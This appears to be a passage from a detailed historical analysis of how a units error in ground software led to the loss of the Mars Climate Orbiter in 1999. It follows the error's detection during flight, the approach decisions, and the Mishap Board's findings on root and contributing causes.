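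The strongest evidence that nobody had properly tested the chain came after launch. The navigators could not use the desaturation files at first, because the files had several format errors and specified the spacecraft's attitude incorrectly. Even a simple trial with JPL's software before launch should have revealed that something was wrong. Fixing these faults took four months, and the navigators began using the files in April 1999, with the impulse still in pound-seconds.

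## The error shows in flight, December 1998 to August 1999

For the first four months of the flight, the navigators could not use the desaturation files because their formats and attitude data were faulty. NASA's Mishap Board traced the attitude fault to incorrect specifications for the quaternion, a set of four numbers that describes which way an object is facing. The navigators needed those numbers because a thruster turns with the spacecraft, so the direction of its push depends on which way the spacecraft is facing. If the quaternion was wrong, the calculated path would shift in the wrong direction even if the impulse was correct.

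As a stopgap, Lockheed Martin emailed the navigators when a desaturation firing was taking place. The navigators tried to work out the size and direction of the push themselves, presumably by comparing Doppler readings from before and after the firing. This method can measure the part of a push that points toward or away from the Earth, but for the rest they had to make assumptions about a spacecraft they barely knew.

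The wrong units did no harm in these months, because the file's figures were not yet part of the navigators' model. The Mishap Board's summary describes small errors entering the estimate over the whole nine-month journey, but the pound-seconds can only have contributed from April 1999, about five and a half months before arrival. Errors before then would have come from the navigators' own rough modelling. (They may later have gone back and refitted the early months using the files, but the board does not mention it.)

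Repairing the files was also a chance to find the units error. Anyone who went back to the interface specification to correct the format could have seen the requirement for newton-seconds in the same document. But a programmer can also repair a format by changing the file until the receiving software accepts it. That method can miss a units error, because the software will probably stop or produce obvious nonsense if two columns are in the wrong order, but it will read a number in the wrong units without reporting an error.

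### The discrepancy in April

Within about a week of starting to use the repaired files, the navigators could see that something was still wrong. The files seemed to understate how much each firing disturbed the spacecraft's path. The units error caused this discrepancy, and the orbiter was still five months from Mars. If the files had worked from the start, the navigators might have noticed the discrepancy in December, with nine months to find the cause.

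NASA's Mishap Board found that through the spring and summer, people at the working level were concerned about disagreements between navigation solutions. A solution is a complete estimate of the spacecraft's path, and navigators usually calculate several, using different selections of the tracking data. If the force model is right, the solutions should agree to within the accuracy of the measurements, so persistent disagreement suggests that the model may be wrong. The navigators also noted that the Doppler readings around the desaturation firings did not match what they expected.

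So the navigators knew from April that something was wrong with their model of the firings, but they could not easily tell how large the error was or what caused it.

### Why the tracking data could not settle it

The difficulty was partly geometric, since Doppler readings show only the part of a push that lies along the line to Earth:

visible part = Δv × cos(angle between the push and the line to Earth)

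A push straight at the Earth is fully visible from there, while one at 90 degrees to the line of sight is not visible at all. The Mishap Board reported that the major component of the thrust was perpendicular to the line of sight but gave no angle, so this example assumes 88 degrees. The one-second firing from the previous section changed the spacecraft's velocity by 1.43 millimetres per second, of which 0.05 would be visible from Earth. A navigator using the file's figure of 0.32 millimetres per second would expect to see 0.011. The mismatch is about 0.04 millimetres per second, or 14 centimetres an hour, on a spacecraft many millions of kilometres away.

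The ratio between the two visible parts is still 4.45, whatever the angle. In principle, a navigator who could measure it well enough, over enough firings, would see the conversion factor from pounds to newtons in the data. But when a push is almost sideways, a small error in its direction looks the same as a large error in its size. If the true angle were 81 degrees instead of 88, the visible part of the push would also be about 4.45 times as large as expected, even if the impulse were correct.

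The mismatch therefore had several possible explanations. The spacecraft might have been facing a few degrees away from the direction given in the file, which was plausible because the attitude data had been wrong until that month. A thruster might have been stronger than in the manufacturer's model, or the allowance for sunlight might have been off. The board's account does not record which of these the navigators considered. The board reported that an error along the line of sight was detectable in the tracking data and that the navigators did not fully understand its significance.

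The navigators' unfamiliarity with the spacecraft made this worse. According to NASA's Mishap Board, they responded to the unexplained residual by trying to measure it with more navigation analysis. That was reasonable, but more analysis of the same tracking data could not make a sideways push much easier to see, so they needed information from the people who knew the thrusters.

The thrust was also mostly perpendicular to the direction of flight, which made the error dangerous as well as hard to see. At the orbiter's approach speed, an error of 170 kilometres along the path would have changed its arrival time by only about half a minute, but the error across the path brought it closer to Mars than the navigators calculated. The Space Review, in a commentary on the loss, says the error was "in the wrong direction". This was partly bad luck, because an equal error the other way would have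 taken the orbiter past Mars well above the atmosphere.

### Ten to fourteen times as many firings

The navigators expected the thrusters to fire rarely, as they had on Mars Global Surveyor, which would have made errors in modeling each firing matter much less. Instead, the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as expected because engineers had dropped "barbecue" mode, a daily flip of the spacecraft that would have cancelled the twist from sunlight.

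This decision made navigation harder, but it may well have been the right one for the spacecraft itself. The thrusters could slow the wheels whenever necessary, and all the spacecraft's systems worked normally until it reached Mars.

Nobody had told the navigators about the change. NASA's Mishap Board treated this as a failure of system engineering, since system engineers should notice when a change made to help one group creates a problem for another. The board's second report gave the effect of solar pressure on the spacecraft's rotation as an example of something the navigators did not know.

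The navigators must have noticed fairly early how often the thrusters were firing, because they were receiving emails about it. But they could not easily judge what the frequency meant without knowing the reason for it. A navigator who knew about the single wing and the cancelled flip would have known that the firings would continue at this rate all the way to Mars, and would have expected them to push the spacecraft in much the same direction each time, because sunlight was always twisting it the same way.

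The direction matters because random errors tend to cancel. If a hundred firings each had an error of the same size but in a random direction, forward or back, the total velocity error would typically be about ten times the error in one firing. If all the errors pointed the same way, the total would be a hundred times the error in one. The units error accumulated in this second way because it understated every firing by the same factor and the firings themselves had a preferred direction.

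### From millimetres per second to kilometres

The one-second firing shows how such a small quantity could matter. The file's figure left out 1.11 of the 1.43 millimetres per second. If nobody corrected the omission for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the spacecraft would move away from its calculated position by:

0.00111 metres per second × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 9,600 metres

That is 9.6 kilometres from one second of thrust. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that the spacecraft made one such firing every day for 100 days, always in the same direction. The first error would have 100 days to act and the last almost none, so on average each would have about 50. The total would be:

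100 × 0.00111 metres per second × 4,320,000 seconds ≈ 480,000 metres

or 480 kilometres. With a firing only every ten days, the total would be about 48 kilometres. Doubling the length of the flight would roughly quadruple the total, because there would be twice as many firings and each would have twice as long to act.

These sums show the scale of the problem but do not reconstruct the flight, partly because they ignore gravity. The real spacecraft and the calculated one were both travelling around the Sun, and a small sideways push puts a spacecraft on a slightly different orbit. The distance between the two orbits does not grow steadily, and for some pushes it eventually shrinks again. Close to Mars, the planet's gravity bends the path further.

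The sums also leave out the navigators' repeated refitting of their model to new tracking data. Each new fit pulled the estimate back toward the true path, at least in the directions that tracking measured well, so the remaining error was mainly in the directions it measured badly. The spacecraft also made course corrections, which the sums ignore, and a correction based on a wrong estimate could build the error into the actual path.

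A rough estimate still helps to separate the effect of the units error from that of the extra firings. The orbiter's first pass was about 169 kilometres below its target height of 226 kilometres. If the shortfall was proportional to the number of firings, it would have been between 12 and 17 kilometres with as few firings as the navigators expected. The target was 146 kilometres above the lowest survivable height, so the orbiter would probably have survived the units error if the engineers had kept the daily flip, though this estimate depends on all the simplifications above.

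With the right units, the navigators could have modelled the frequent firings and aimed accordingly, so the flip's cancellation was not the real cause. NASA's Mishap Board named the failure to use metric units as the one root cause, and described the extra firings, coupled with the wrong units, as contributing to the loss. *Planning Effective Project Reviews*, which NASA added to its collection of lessons in 2000, gives the root cause as "cumulative navigation errors". That wording better reflects how the coding mistake took many firings and many months to become fatal, but it is less useful for finding out whose work went wrong.

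### The spacecraft's own figures

The spacecraft routinely sent Earth its own, correct velocity figures for the thruster firings, so the navigators could have found out how hard the thrusters were pushing without relying on the tracking data.

Here is what they would have seen if they had known about the onboard figures and put them next to those derived from the desaturation file. The firings are invented, and use a single 0.9-newton thruster and the spacecraft's launch mass:

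| Length of firing | Spacecraft's figure | Figure from the file | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.43 mm/s | 0.32 mm/s | 1.11 mm/s | 4.45 |
| 2 seconds | 2.86 mm/s | 0.64 mm/s | 2.22 mm/s | 4.45 |
| 4 seconds | 5.72 mm/s | 1.29 mm/s | 4.44 mm/s | 4.45 |

The ratio stays the same from one firing to the next, even though the difference changes. A leaking valve or misaligned thruster would be unlikely to produce a constant ratio, and an engineer who has worked with both systems of units would have a good chance of recognising it. The comparison also avoids the problem of geometry, because it does not depend on the Earth's position.

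NASA's Mishap Board suggested a slightly different check, comparing the spacecraft's figures with the tracking data, and thought that doing this early might have uncovered the problem. The onboard software calculated the push from the firing time and a model of the thruster, much as the ground program did, rather than measuring it. If the manufacturer's model had been wrong, both figures would have been wrong, and only the tracking data could have revealed it. But comparing the onboard and ground calculations would have been a quicker way to find a mistake that was only in the ground software.

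It is strange that the navigators went so long without knowing about data that bore directly on their work. The board linked this to their belief that the orbiter was closely related to Mars Global Surveyor, which led them to learn too little about the new spacecraft. There may also have been a practical obstacle. The second report from NASA's board says that the navigators could not receive telemetry from the ground system for almost six months, but it does not explain how this fits with the four months of faulty files. If the six months began at launch, they ended in early June 1999, so the navigators may have had no direct way to see the onboard figures for much of the flight. That still left more than three months before arrival, and the engineers in Denver could presumably have told them about the figures at any time.

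### Emails and the missing anomaly report

When the navigators found conflicts in their data, they tried to resolve them by email, where a question could go unanswered or get a plausible reply that ended the conversation. JPL had a formal procedure for such problems, the Incident, Surprise, Anomaly report ("anomaly report"), which stayed open until someone had dealt with it. According to the second report from NASA's board, nobody submitted one about the anomalies affecting the desaturation software.

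Some members of the team did not know what anomaly reports were for. In its second report, the board criticised the managers more harshly, saying they had not given people the sense of authority and responsibility that would have led them to publicise the problems they found. It placed the lack of discipline in reporting and following up problems "at the heart of" the navigation failure. NASA's Young team likewise listed the anomalies that nobody adequately pursued during the flight among the causes of the loss.

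An anomaly report alone would not have solved the problem, because someone could have closed it with a wrong explanation, and several explanations were plausible. NASA's *Mission Assurance During Mars Climate Orbiter Operations* (2000) notes that the operations project also had no mission assurance manager to follow up on such reports, although the orbiter had had one during development.

Still, a report would have had a good chance of reaching the right people. It was hard to tell from tracking data in Pasadena why the firings looked larger than the values in the file, but much easier in Denver, where Lockheed Martin's engineers operated the spacecraft and had access to the small-forces program. Engineers found the cause within a week of the loss. They had more reason to look by then, but the program and the specification had both existed since before launch.

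The two groups were not talking enough for this to happen informally. NASA's Mishap Board found that the navigators did not communicate their concerns effectively to the spacecraft operators or the project's managers, and that the operators did not understand those concerns. The navigators were also isolated within JPL. The board saw little evidence of contact between them and their supervisors in JPL's navigation section, which did not know what analyses and assumptions they were using. No independent group of navigators regularly reviewed their work.

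Past success probably contributed to this lack of attention. JPL had navigated spacecraft between the planets for 30 years, and the board found a widespread view that "Orbiting Mars is routine."

The Space Review puts more of the blame on management, saying that managers refused to respond to the navigators' concerns until the navigators could "prove the probe was off course". The Mishap Board's reports describe a less deliberate failure, in which the team raised its worries ineffectively and managers had not made it easy to raise them. The commentary is also loose with at least one figure, putting the orbiter "a few hundred kilometers" too low when the board's figure is about 170. But if managers did ask for proof, the tracking data were badly suited to provide it, because Doppler could hardly detect the sideways push that was moving the spacecraft off course. It would have been more sensible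 to ask the team to explain the discrepancy before the orbiter got to Mars, whether or not anyone could yet show that the path was wrong.

By the end of August 1999, the navigators had known for more than four months that their model of the firings was wrong. They were still using the files, and the orbiter was less than four weeks from Mars.

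## The approach, the loss and the discovery, September 1999

The navigators calculated the fourth correction on 8 September 1999, and the orbiter carried it out as planned a week later. According to NASA's Mishap Board, the navigators expected it to put the first periapsis, during the engine burn, at 226 kilometres and the second, one orbit later, at 210 kilometres, a suitable height for starting the descent into aerobraking. But they had based the correction on an estimated path that left out most of the push from the desaturation firings.

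Their estimate of the first periapsis then fell steadily:

| When | First periapsis | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 15 September | 226 km | Target of the fourth correction |
| The following week | 150 to 170 km | New tracking data |
| 23 September, about an hour before the burn | As low as 110 km | Tracking during the last day, with Mars pulling strongly |
| After the loss | 57 km | All tracking up to the last signal, with corrected thruster figures |

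On the day of the loss, JPL's *NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter Believed to be Lost* (1999) gave the lowest survivable height as 85 kilometres, slightly above the board's figure of 80. In it, Richard Cook, who managed the operations project, said the planned height had been about 150 kilometres. That looks like the final week's estimate, not the original target. It probably explains why early news stories reported that the orbiter arrived about 100 kilometres too low, when the board's figure was about 170.

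The first drop in the estimated height, of 56 to 76 kilometres, was a serious warning. SpaceDaily's *Was Danger To Mars Probe Ignored* (1999) reported that JPL expected to know the height to within 10 kilometres. The article relied largely on a story in Aviation Week and on an anonymous engineer. It took the drop as a sign that the spacecraft had veered off course during the fourth correction. More likely, the burn went well and new tracking data were slowly revealing an older error.

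### Three fits to the tracking data

During the approach, the navigators estimated the orbiter's path in three ways, using Doppler and range readings together, Doppler alone, and range alone. The Doppler-only estimates consistently put the orbiter closer to Mars than the others did. Nobody resolved the disagreement before the orbiter arrived.

NASA's board does not explain why the Doppler solutions were the lower ones. The general reason the solutions disagreed is that no path in the navigators' model could match all the readings. When a push is missing from the model, the software compensates by adjusting other parts of it. The adjustment that best fits the Doppler readings may not fit the range readings, so the two solutions can have different errors.

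Combining the readings can hide the problem. In its basic form, the software looks for the path that gives the smallest total of:

((actual reading − predicted reading) ÷ expected error)²

The expected error usually allows for noise in the measurements, but not for a force missing from the model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Doppler data alone give a periapsis of 100 kilometres and range data alone give 180, each with an expected error of 10 kilometres. Averaging the two gives 140 kilometres with an expected error of only 7. This result looks more certain than either estimate, although the two are 80 kilometres apart and at least one must be badly wrong.

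According to SpaceDaily, the apparent error in the estimates fell back to the usual 10 kilometres from 18 to 21 September, although the real error was around 100 kilometres. Its anonymous source thought that JPL had assumed its usual accuracy because earlier missions had achieved it. But software that allowed only for measurement noise could have produced the same false confidence without anyone ignoring the data.

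The Doppler-only solutions, which predicted a lower arrival, were closer to the truth. The navigators could not have been sure of that at the time, but an orbiter that arrived too high might need more fuel or a longer period of aerobraking, while one that arrived too low would be lost. A lower arrival therefore warranted a plan even if the navigators thought it less likely.

### The decision not to make a fifth correction

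The flight plan allowed for an optional fifth correction. NASA's board describes it mainly as a way to raise the second periapsis to a safe height, but in an emergency the team could also have used it shortly before the engine burn to raise the first periapsis.

The correction was planned for 20 September, three days before arrival. SpaceDaily reported that the team seriously considered using it to raise the path by 40 kilometres, but that the project's managers decided against this on 19 September. They worried that an extra manoeuvre might put the spacecraft into safe mode, in which it would stop its programmed activities and wait for instructions. If it stayed in safe mode for several days, it would miss the insertion burn and fly past Mars. The managers thought this risk outweighed the benefit of a higher path "based on shaky navigation data". Their altitude estimate of 150 to 180 kilometres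 still seemed comfortably above the survival limit, which Aviation Week gave as 85 to 98 kilometres.

The worry about safe mode was reasonable, since the orbiter had only one chance to enter orbit. But unreliable data were a poor reason not to correct the path. The estimate had just fallen by more than five times its supposed accuracy for reasons nobody understood, and another fall of the same size could have taken it below the limit. Even the modest correction under discussion would have added 40 kilometres to the reconstructed height of 57, and might have saved the spacecraft.

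NASA's board gave other reasons for the decision. The operations team had not attempted the analysis, tests and procedures needed to make the correction for safety reasons. The spacecraft's timeline for orbit insertion also took priority, and it left no time to send up a correction, carry it out and check the result by tracking. NASA's Young team likewise blamed inadequate preparation.

The team was also concerned about Mars Polar Lander, because changing the planned orbit could have prolonged aerobraking past the date when the lander needed the orbiter as a relay. This was a weak reason to accept a risk to the orbiter. The plan left 23 days between the end of aerobraking and the landing, the lander had other ways to communicate with Earth, and losing the orbiter would end its relay service altogether.

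In its second report, NASA's board added that the decision had not adequately involved the mission's scientists, who knew the most about Mars and the mission's aims. It also found that the project had no process such as fault-tree analysis, which works backward from a failure to the events that could cause it. An analysis of how the orbiter could be lost would very likely have included arriving too low, and would have given the team a reason to prepare the fifth correction months earlier.

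It is less clear who asked for the correction. NASA's board wrote only that people discussed a request "verbally" shortly before the onboard insertion procedure began. According to NASA's safety case study (2009), the discussion took place in the last hour and the navigators themselves decided to keep to the plan. According to SpaceDaily, managers made the decision four days before arrival. There may have been two discussions. Some people at a meeting of navigators, propulsion engineers and managers reportedly remembered agreeing to make the correction. If they were right, the team may have dropped an agreed manoeuvre without a clear decision, which is more plausible because people on the project were unsure who the mission manager was.

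James Oberg, the journalist who disputed the units requirement, blamed the managers. In *Houston, we have a problem* (2000), he wrote that they did not take the navigators' worries seriously, assumed all was well unless someone could prove otherwise, and later blamed the navigators for not documenting their concerns properly. The Mishap Board instead found that the navigators had not communicated their concerns effectively. Both accounts could be true, because a manager can easily dismiss a worry raised only in conversation or by email. But Oberg names no witness in the article for his version, so it is weaker evidence than the board's meetings with the navigation team.

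A more specific accusation is probably wrong, at least in its timing. SpaceDaily repeated a rumour from ABC News that the navigators had known ten days before the loss that the path was too low, and that their leader had personally warned Thomas Gavin of JPL. "That never happened," Gavin told ABC. Ten days before the loss was 13 September, two days before the fourth correction. If the navigators had known then that the path was too low, they could have changed that correction. According to the board, the estimates fell only after the correction was made.

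### Whether there was still time

The closer the orbiter came to Mars, the harder it had to push to change its path by a given distance. Ignoring gravity, the sideways change in velocity it needed was:

Δv = distance to move the path ÷ time left

The table applies this to a shift of 100 kilometres. It assumes that the orbiter fires its four larger thrusters, of 22 newtons each, in the same direction, and still has its launch mass. (SpaceDaily says that the main engine made the larger corrections, but the board's mission plan shows it firing only for orbit insertion.)

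| Time before arrival | Change in velocity | Firing time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.39 m/s | 3 seconds |
| 1 day | 1.2 m/s | 8 seconds |
| 6 hours | 4.6 m/s | 33 seconds |
| 1 hour | 28 m/s | 3 minutes 20 seconds |

Gravity would change these figures somewhat, but the thrusters were clearly strong enough at every stage. The team lacked preparation and a reliable estimate of the spacecraft's path.

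Before 15 September, the navigators could have corrected the trajectory without an extra manoeuvre by aiming the fourth correction differently. On 20 September, a few seconds of thrust would have been enough. By the last day, the team would have had to fit a correction around the insertion sequence, using procedures it had never tested.

A team that had prepared might still have been able to correct the orbiter's course six hours before arrival. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) records that the lander made its own fifth course correction 6.5 hours before it reached the atmosphere in December.

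Probably no one could have known the orbiter's true height that early, though. Tracking improved sharply near the end because a planet's pull on a spacecraft grows with the inverse square of the distance. At the planned speed, the orbiter was roughly 65,000 kilometres from Mars six hours before arrival and 15,000 kilometres away one hour before, so the pull became nearly 20 times as strong. A path closer to the planet would change the orbiter's speed differently, and the Doppler readings would increasingly show the difference.

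Aviation Week, as quoted by SpaceDaily, reported that the tracking data were good enough six to eight hours before the burn to show a fatally low height of 57 kilometres. It said that managers did not learn this until an hour before the burn because of data processing and a shift change. If so, the delay may have deprived the team of its last real chance to act.

Cook had given a slightly different account on the day of the loss. In JPL's announcement, he said that a review of the last six to eight hours of data before arrival showed a height of about 60 kilometres. The last of those data came in at arrival, so nobody could have had all of them six hours earlier. The board's timeline fits this account better, since an hour before the burn the navigators estimated a height as low as 110 kilometres, not 57. However, the wrong thruster figures in their model may have kept that estimate too high,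 so the tracking data could have contained a stronger warning than the estimate did.

At 110 kilometres the orbiter would have been near the height planned for aerobraking and still 30 kilometres above the board's limit. That estimate was alarming but did not prove that the orbiter was lost. Landis (2000), in *UPI (JimO) on MPL Fatal Flaw*, quotes Oberg's later claim that officials had "terrifying indications of imminent failure" before the arrival and did not disclose them. If Oberg meant the last-hour estimate, officials withheld it only briefly, because JPL described the low approach publicly the same day.

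A correction in the last hour was hardly practical. Signals took almost eleven minutes each way. If the hour is counted to the moment when Earth would see the burn begin, a command had to leave within about 38 minutes to reach the orbiter before the burn. The orbiter was also due to fold away its solar wing 20 minutes before the burn. To complete a correction before then, the team would have had to design, check and transmit an untested manoeuvre in less than 20 minutes, with no time to measure the result.

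### The last minutes

The insertion sequence began at 08:41 UTC on 23 September (1:41 a.m. in California), when the orbiter was due to stow its solar wing. It was due to turn its engine to the correct orientation at 08:50 and open the valves that pressurised its fuel tanks at 08:56. The engine started at 09:00:46. The burn was supposed to last 16 minutes and 23 seconds, most of it out of sight behind Mars.

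NASA's board found that all the orbiter's systems worked normally until its signal disappeared. The commands for the burn suited the path the navigators had calculated, but the orbiter was on a lower one. Oberg (1999) wrote in *Why the Mars probe*, in IEEE Spectrum, that flight controllers sent "erroneous steering commands" as the orbiter neared the planet, which is misleading if it suggests that the instruction for the burn was faulty.

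The team expected Mars to block the spacecraft's signal at 09:05:41, but it disappeared 49 seconds early, at 09:04:52. A lower path would explain this, because a spacecraft passing closer to the planet follows a more sharply curved path and can go behind it sooner. The early disappearance therefore does not mean that the spacecraft broke up at that moment, and the board placed the loss some time after the orbiter had gone behind Mars.

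The controllers expected the signal to return about 21 minutes later, at around 09:27. It did not, and they kept trying to make contact until 25 September.

Nobody saw what happened to the spacecraft. JPL spokesman Frank O'Donnell gave the most detailed account in *Metric mishap caused loss of NASA orbiter*. He said the propulsion system overheated in the atmosphere and stopped working, which probably cut the burn short. By his account, the orbiter then passed through the atmosphere and back into space, and may now be circling the Sun.

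A rough calculation shows that this is possible. The engine slowed the orbiter by about 1 metre per second every second, so the orbiter had lost only about 250 of the roughly 500 metres per second it needed to lose to stay at Mars when the signal disappeared. If the engine stopped soon afterwards and drag did not make up the difference, the spacecraft would have been moving too fast to stay in orbit.

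In other accounts, the orbiter burned up, crashed, or drifted around Mars as a wreck. The Mishap Board left open whether it broke up or escaped, which seems right because there are no tracking data after the last signal.

### How the units error came to light

JPL suspected a navigation error from the first day. On Friday 24 September, a review team of about ten navigation specialists, many recently retired from the laboratory, began looking for the cause.

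On Monday 27 September the operations navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers, who knew the thrusters, about discrepancies in their model of the velocity changes that they had noticed in April. According to NASA's board, the discussion led them to discover two days later that the desaturation file was in pound-seconds. The review team reported the cause to Gavin the same day.

The navigators then calculated a periapsis of 57 kilometres, close to the 60 that Cook had announced six days before anyone identified the units error. This agreement gives the units explanation only limited support, because both results used tracking from the last hours, when the pull of Mars revealed the orbiter's height fairly directly. The results would probably have been similar whatever had pushed the orbiter off course. The board does not report a stronger test, which would be to correct the thruster figures,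 use only the tracking from before the final approach, and see whether the model still predicted a height near 57 kilometres.

JPL announced the mix-up of units as a preliminary finding on 30 September, a week after the loss. A second JPL panel was already studying why nobody had caught the mistake. John Casani, who had retired as the laboratory's chief engineer two months earlier, led that panel. Gavin told CNN that the panel would ask how the English units had got into the system, how the data had passed from one team to the other, and why the Doppler checks had not exposed the mistake.

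## What the Mishap Board found, October and November 1999

Three groups investigated the loss of the orbiter. Frank Jordan led JPL's peer review team of navigation specialists, which had started work the day after the loss and looked for the technical cause. John Casani led JPL's Special Review Board, which included experts from outside the laboratory and asked why nobody had caught the mistake. On 15 October NASA set up its own Mishap Board under Arthur Stephenson, director of the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama.

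Casani's panel finished its report, numbered D-18441, on 11 November 1999, one day after NASA released the Mishap Board's. In its later report on the lander, JPL wrote that D-18441 had findings and recommendations in 13 areas, 12 of them relevant to the lander. No copy seems to be available online, which is an important gap because the panel's job was to explain how the error got past JPL's checks. An archived JPL web page, *Mars Review Panel Reports*, lists only the Mishap Board's second report and a separate study of Faster, Better, Cheaper.

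The inquiries overlapped. Both JPL groups presented draft findings to the Mishap Board in October, and Casani and Jordan were on its list of observers. Robert Sackheim, a propulsion specialist on the Mishap Board, later joined the panel Casani chaired to investigate the loss of the lander.

### How independent the board was

Nine people signed the Mishap Board's first report, and all of them worked for NASA. Three came from Headquarters, three from Marshall, and three from Goddard and Ames. None came from JPL or Lockheed Martin. The board followed a draft of NASA's procedure for investigating mishaps. The version that NASA (2000) issued the following June required members to be federal employees with no stake in the outcome, most of them from outside the programme under investigation. The board would broadly have met that standard.

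The board was less independent of NASA Headquarters. Edward Weiler ran the Office of Space Science, which oversaw the Mars programme. He appointed the board, received its report and approved the report together with Frederick Gregory, NASA's head of safety. The board's executive secretary, Lia LaPiana, worked in Weiler's office.

None of the board's eight contributing causes concerns Headquarters or the budget it set. The board's instructions may explain this omission better than loyalty does. In his letter, Weiler told the board to concentrate first on anything that could help Mars Polar Lander, and nobody could undo years of tight budgets before the landing on 3 December.

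Eight consultants advised the board. One was John Mari, Lockheed Martin's vice-president of product assurance. His job was to check that the company's products met their requirements, so he had an interest in how the board explained a failure of those checks. The rules of June 2000 allowed a chairman to exclude outside consultants from a board's deliberations and barred them from reading or hearing witness testimony. The Mishap Board's report does not record whether Stephenson set similar limits for Mari.

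There is no sign that Mari's presence protected Lockheed Martin from the main finding, since the board placed the root cause in software the company had supplied. But the board did not name any organisation in its statement of the root cause. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team, known as the Young team, stated more directly four months later that Lockheed Martin had provided the data in the wrong units.

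The observers included John McNamee, who had managed the orbiter's development until launch, and Steven Brody, who was responsible for the mission at Headquarters. They could answer questions that outsiders could not, but engineers may have spoken less freely if either man was in the room. The board later criticised the handover from McNamee's project to the operations project.

A similar loss might not have led to a full board under the June 2000 rules. Those rules allowed NASA to have a technical team investigate the failure of an uncrewed "better, faster, cheaper" mission instead, if the head of safety agreed and nobody was hurt.

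### A week of meetings at JPL

The board met at JPL from 18 to 22 October. Engineers from JPL and Lockheed Martin briefed it on the spacecraft, its operations, the navigation plan and the validation of the software. The board's navigation experts met separately with JPL's navigators, and there were other meetings with the propulsion engineers and the project's scientists. One member went to Denver for a review of the lander's descent.

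The board did not mention any separate meeting with the programmers who wrote the small-forces program, which may be why Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer, found so little in its report about how they had worked.

SpaceDaily reported during the week of the meetings that the board's first report would cover recommendations for the lander, and that the root cause would follow in a final report due on 1 February 2000. Instead, the board announced the root cause on 10 November, 26 days after NASA set the board up. It could move this fast partly because JPL had known about the wrong units since 29 September.

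The board's members decided what counted as a cause by alternating between individual brainstorming and group discussion. This is a reasonable way to collect possible causes, but readers cannot check why one factor was counted as a cause and another was not. The board criticised the Mars project for having no fault-tree analysis, yet its own report contains no fault tree of the loss.

### Why there was only one root cause

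The draft procedure defined a root cause of a mishap as "the first causal action or failure to act" that could have been controlled, either by a policy, practice or procedure or by a person following one.

The error began in the code and carried through the desaturation file, the navigators' estimate of the orbiter's path and the fourth correction to the arrival at Mars. A procedure already covered the coding, since the interface specification required newton-seconds. In *Metric mishap caused loss of NASA orbiter*, Thomas Gavin of JPL said that a NASA document from several years earlier had also made the metric system standard for all measurements.

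The board therefore named one root cause, the failure to use metric units in coding the small-forces program. The word "first" in the definition of a root cause made a single answer almost inevitable. Weiler had allowed for more than one in his letter, which he wrote to ask for the "dominant root cause(s)" of the loss.

But the coding was arguably not the first link in the chain. Before anyone wrote the code, managers had given inexperienced programmers too little training and guidance, a failure to act that better policy could have prevented. In its second report, NASA's board itself called this inexperience a key factor in the root cause, so it recognised a cause behind the one it had called first. The board could reply that the definition refers to a chain of events, while inexperience is a condition, but that distinction is weak because the definition explicitly includes failures to act.

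In JPL's announcement of the mix-up on 30 September, Weiler said "The problem here was not the error" and blamed NASA's system engineering and its checks for not detecting it. Six weeks later he approved a report that listed the error as the root cause and the failed checks as contributing causes.

### The eight contributing causes

The draft defined a contributing cause as something that led directly or indirectly to the root cause, or that "contributed to the severity of the mishap". The board found eight. The right-hand column shows whether each one helps explain why the programmers made the error or why the error destroyed the mission.

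| | Contributing cause | What it helps explain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The navigators' model had the wrong velocity changes, and nobody detected this | Why nobody caught the error |
| 2 | The navigators did not know the spacecraft well | Why nobody caught the error |
| 3 | The team did not make the fifth correction | Why nobody averted the loss |
| 4 | System engineering did not manage the move from development to operations | Why nobody caught the error |
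| 5 | Parts of the project communicated poorly | Why nobody caught the error |
| 6 | The navigation team was too small | Why nobody caught the error |
| 7 | Staff had too little training | Both the error and the failure to catch it |
| 8 | Verification and validation did not adequately cover ground software | Both the error and the failure to catch it |

Only the items on training and verification help much in explaining how the error arose, because both cover the programmers' neglect of the interface specification. The first item on the list largely repeats the root cause from the navigators' point of view.

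The other causes fit badly into the board's definitions, which had no proper category for a check that failed. The decision in September 1999 not to make the fifth correction can't have led to a coding mistake made before launch. It could count only as making the mishap more severe, but a successful correction might have prevented the mishap altogether.

When the report came out, Stephenson distinguished more clearly between how the error arose and how it persisted. In NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Failure Board Releases Report* (1999), he said that other factors "allowed this error to be born, and then let it linger and propagate". Most of the eight causes fit the second part of that description, so the list explains why the error survived nine months of flight much better than it explains why the programmers made it.

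### The ten observations

The board also made ten observations about the orbiter, several of them about decisions during the flight. The project had let its safety margins for the arrival shrink and had not properly calculated how far the real path might differ from the estimate. It had spare fuel and spare time for aerobraking but did not use them to allow for an uncertain arrival height. The team had no agreed criteria for deciding whether to make the fifth correction, had no process for reviewing that decision, and did not include scientists who knew Mars well in making it. It also made some other decisions late.

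Most of the remaining observations were about supervision and attitude, such as the poor handover, the lack of a mission assurance manager and the belief that orbiting Mars was routine.

By definition, an observation was something that had not contributed to this mishap but could cause or worsen another. The board did not keep to this. It wrote that inadequate planning for the fifth correction seemed to "play a part in the MCO failure", which would make it a contributing cause. It also wrote that the lack of independent review had contributed to the navigators' missing problems in their data. The border between the two lists is therefore not a reliable guide to what mattered. (Eight further observations dealt only with the lander.)

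### When to stop asking why

NASA's procedure of June 2000 kept the board's definition of a root cause almost word for word but renamed the term "dominant root cause", and it renamed contributing causes "contributing root causes". An appendix gave quite different advice. It advised investigators to ask "why" at least five times and said that a single root cause very rarely produces a mishap. It also defined a root cause a second way, as the most basic reason for a problem that, if corrected, would prevent that problem or many related ones.

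In the same document, NASA gave a worked example of a test aircraft that crashed after ice in or around an airspeed probe caused it to send false readings to the flight computers. In the example, the ice and the false readings are only "what happened", and the dominant root cause is a safety analysis that had not recognised how catastrophic a probe failure could be.

If the board had treated the orbiter in the same way, it would have described the use of pound-seconds as what happened. It would have identified the root cause as the failure to recognise that an error in the small-forces program could destroy the mission, and to check the program accordingly.

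By 2003 NASA had admitted that its documents defined "root cause" in several ways and that people interpreted the term in many ways. NASA's *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003) distinguished the proximate cause, which directly produces a failure, from the root causes behind it. It told investigators to keep asking why until they had identified organisational factors, such as budgets, training and management decisions, had run out of data, or had reached a problem that neither NASA nor its contractor could correct.

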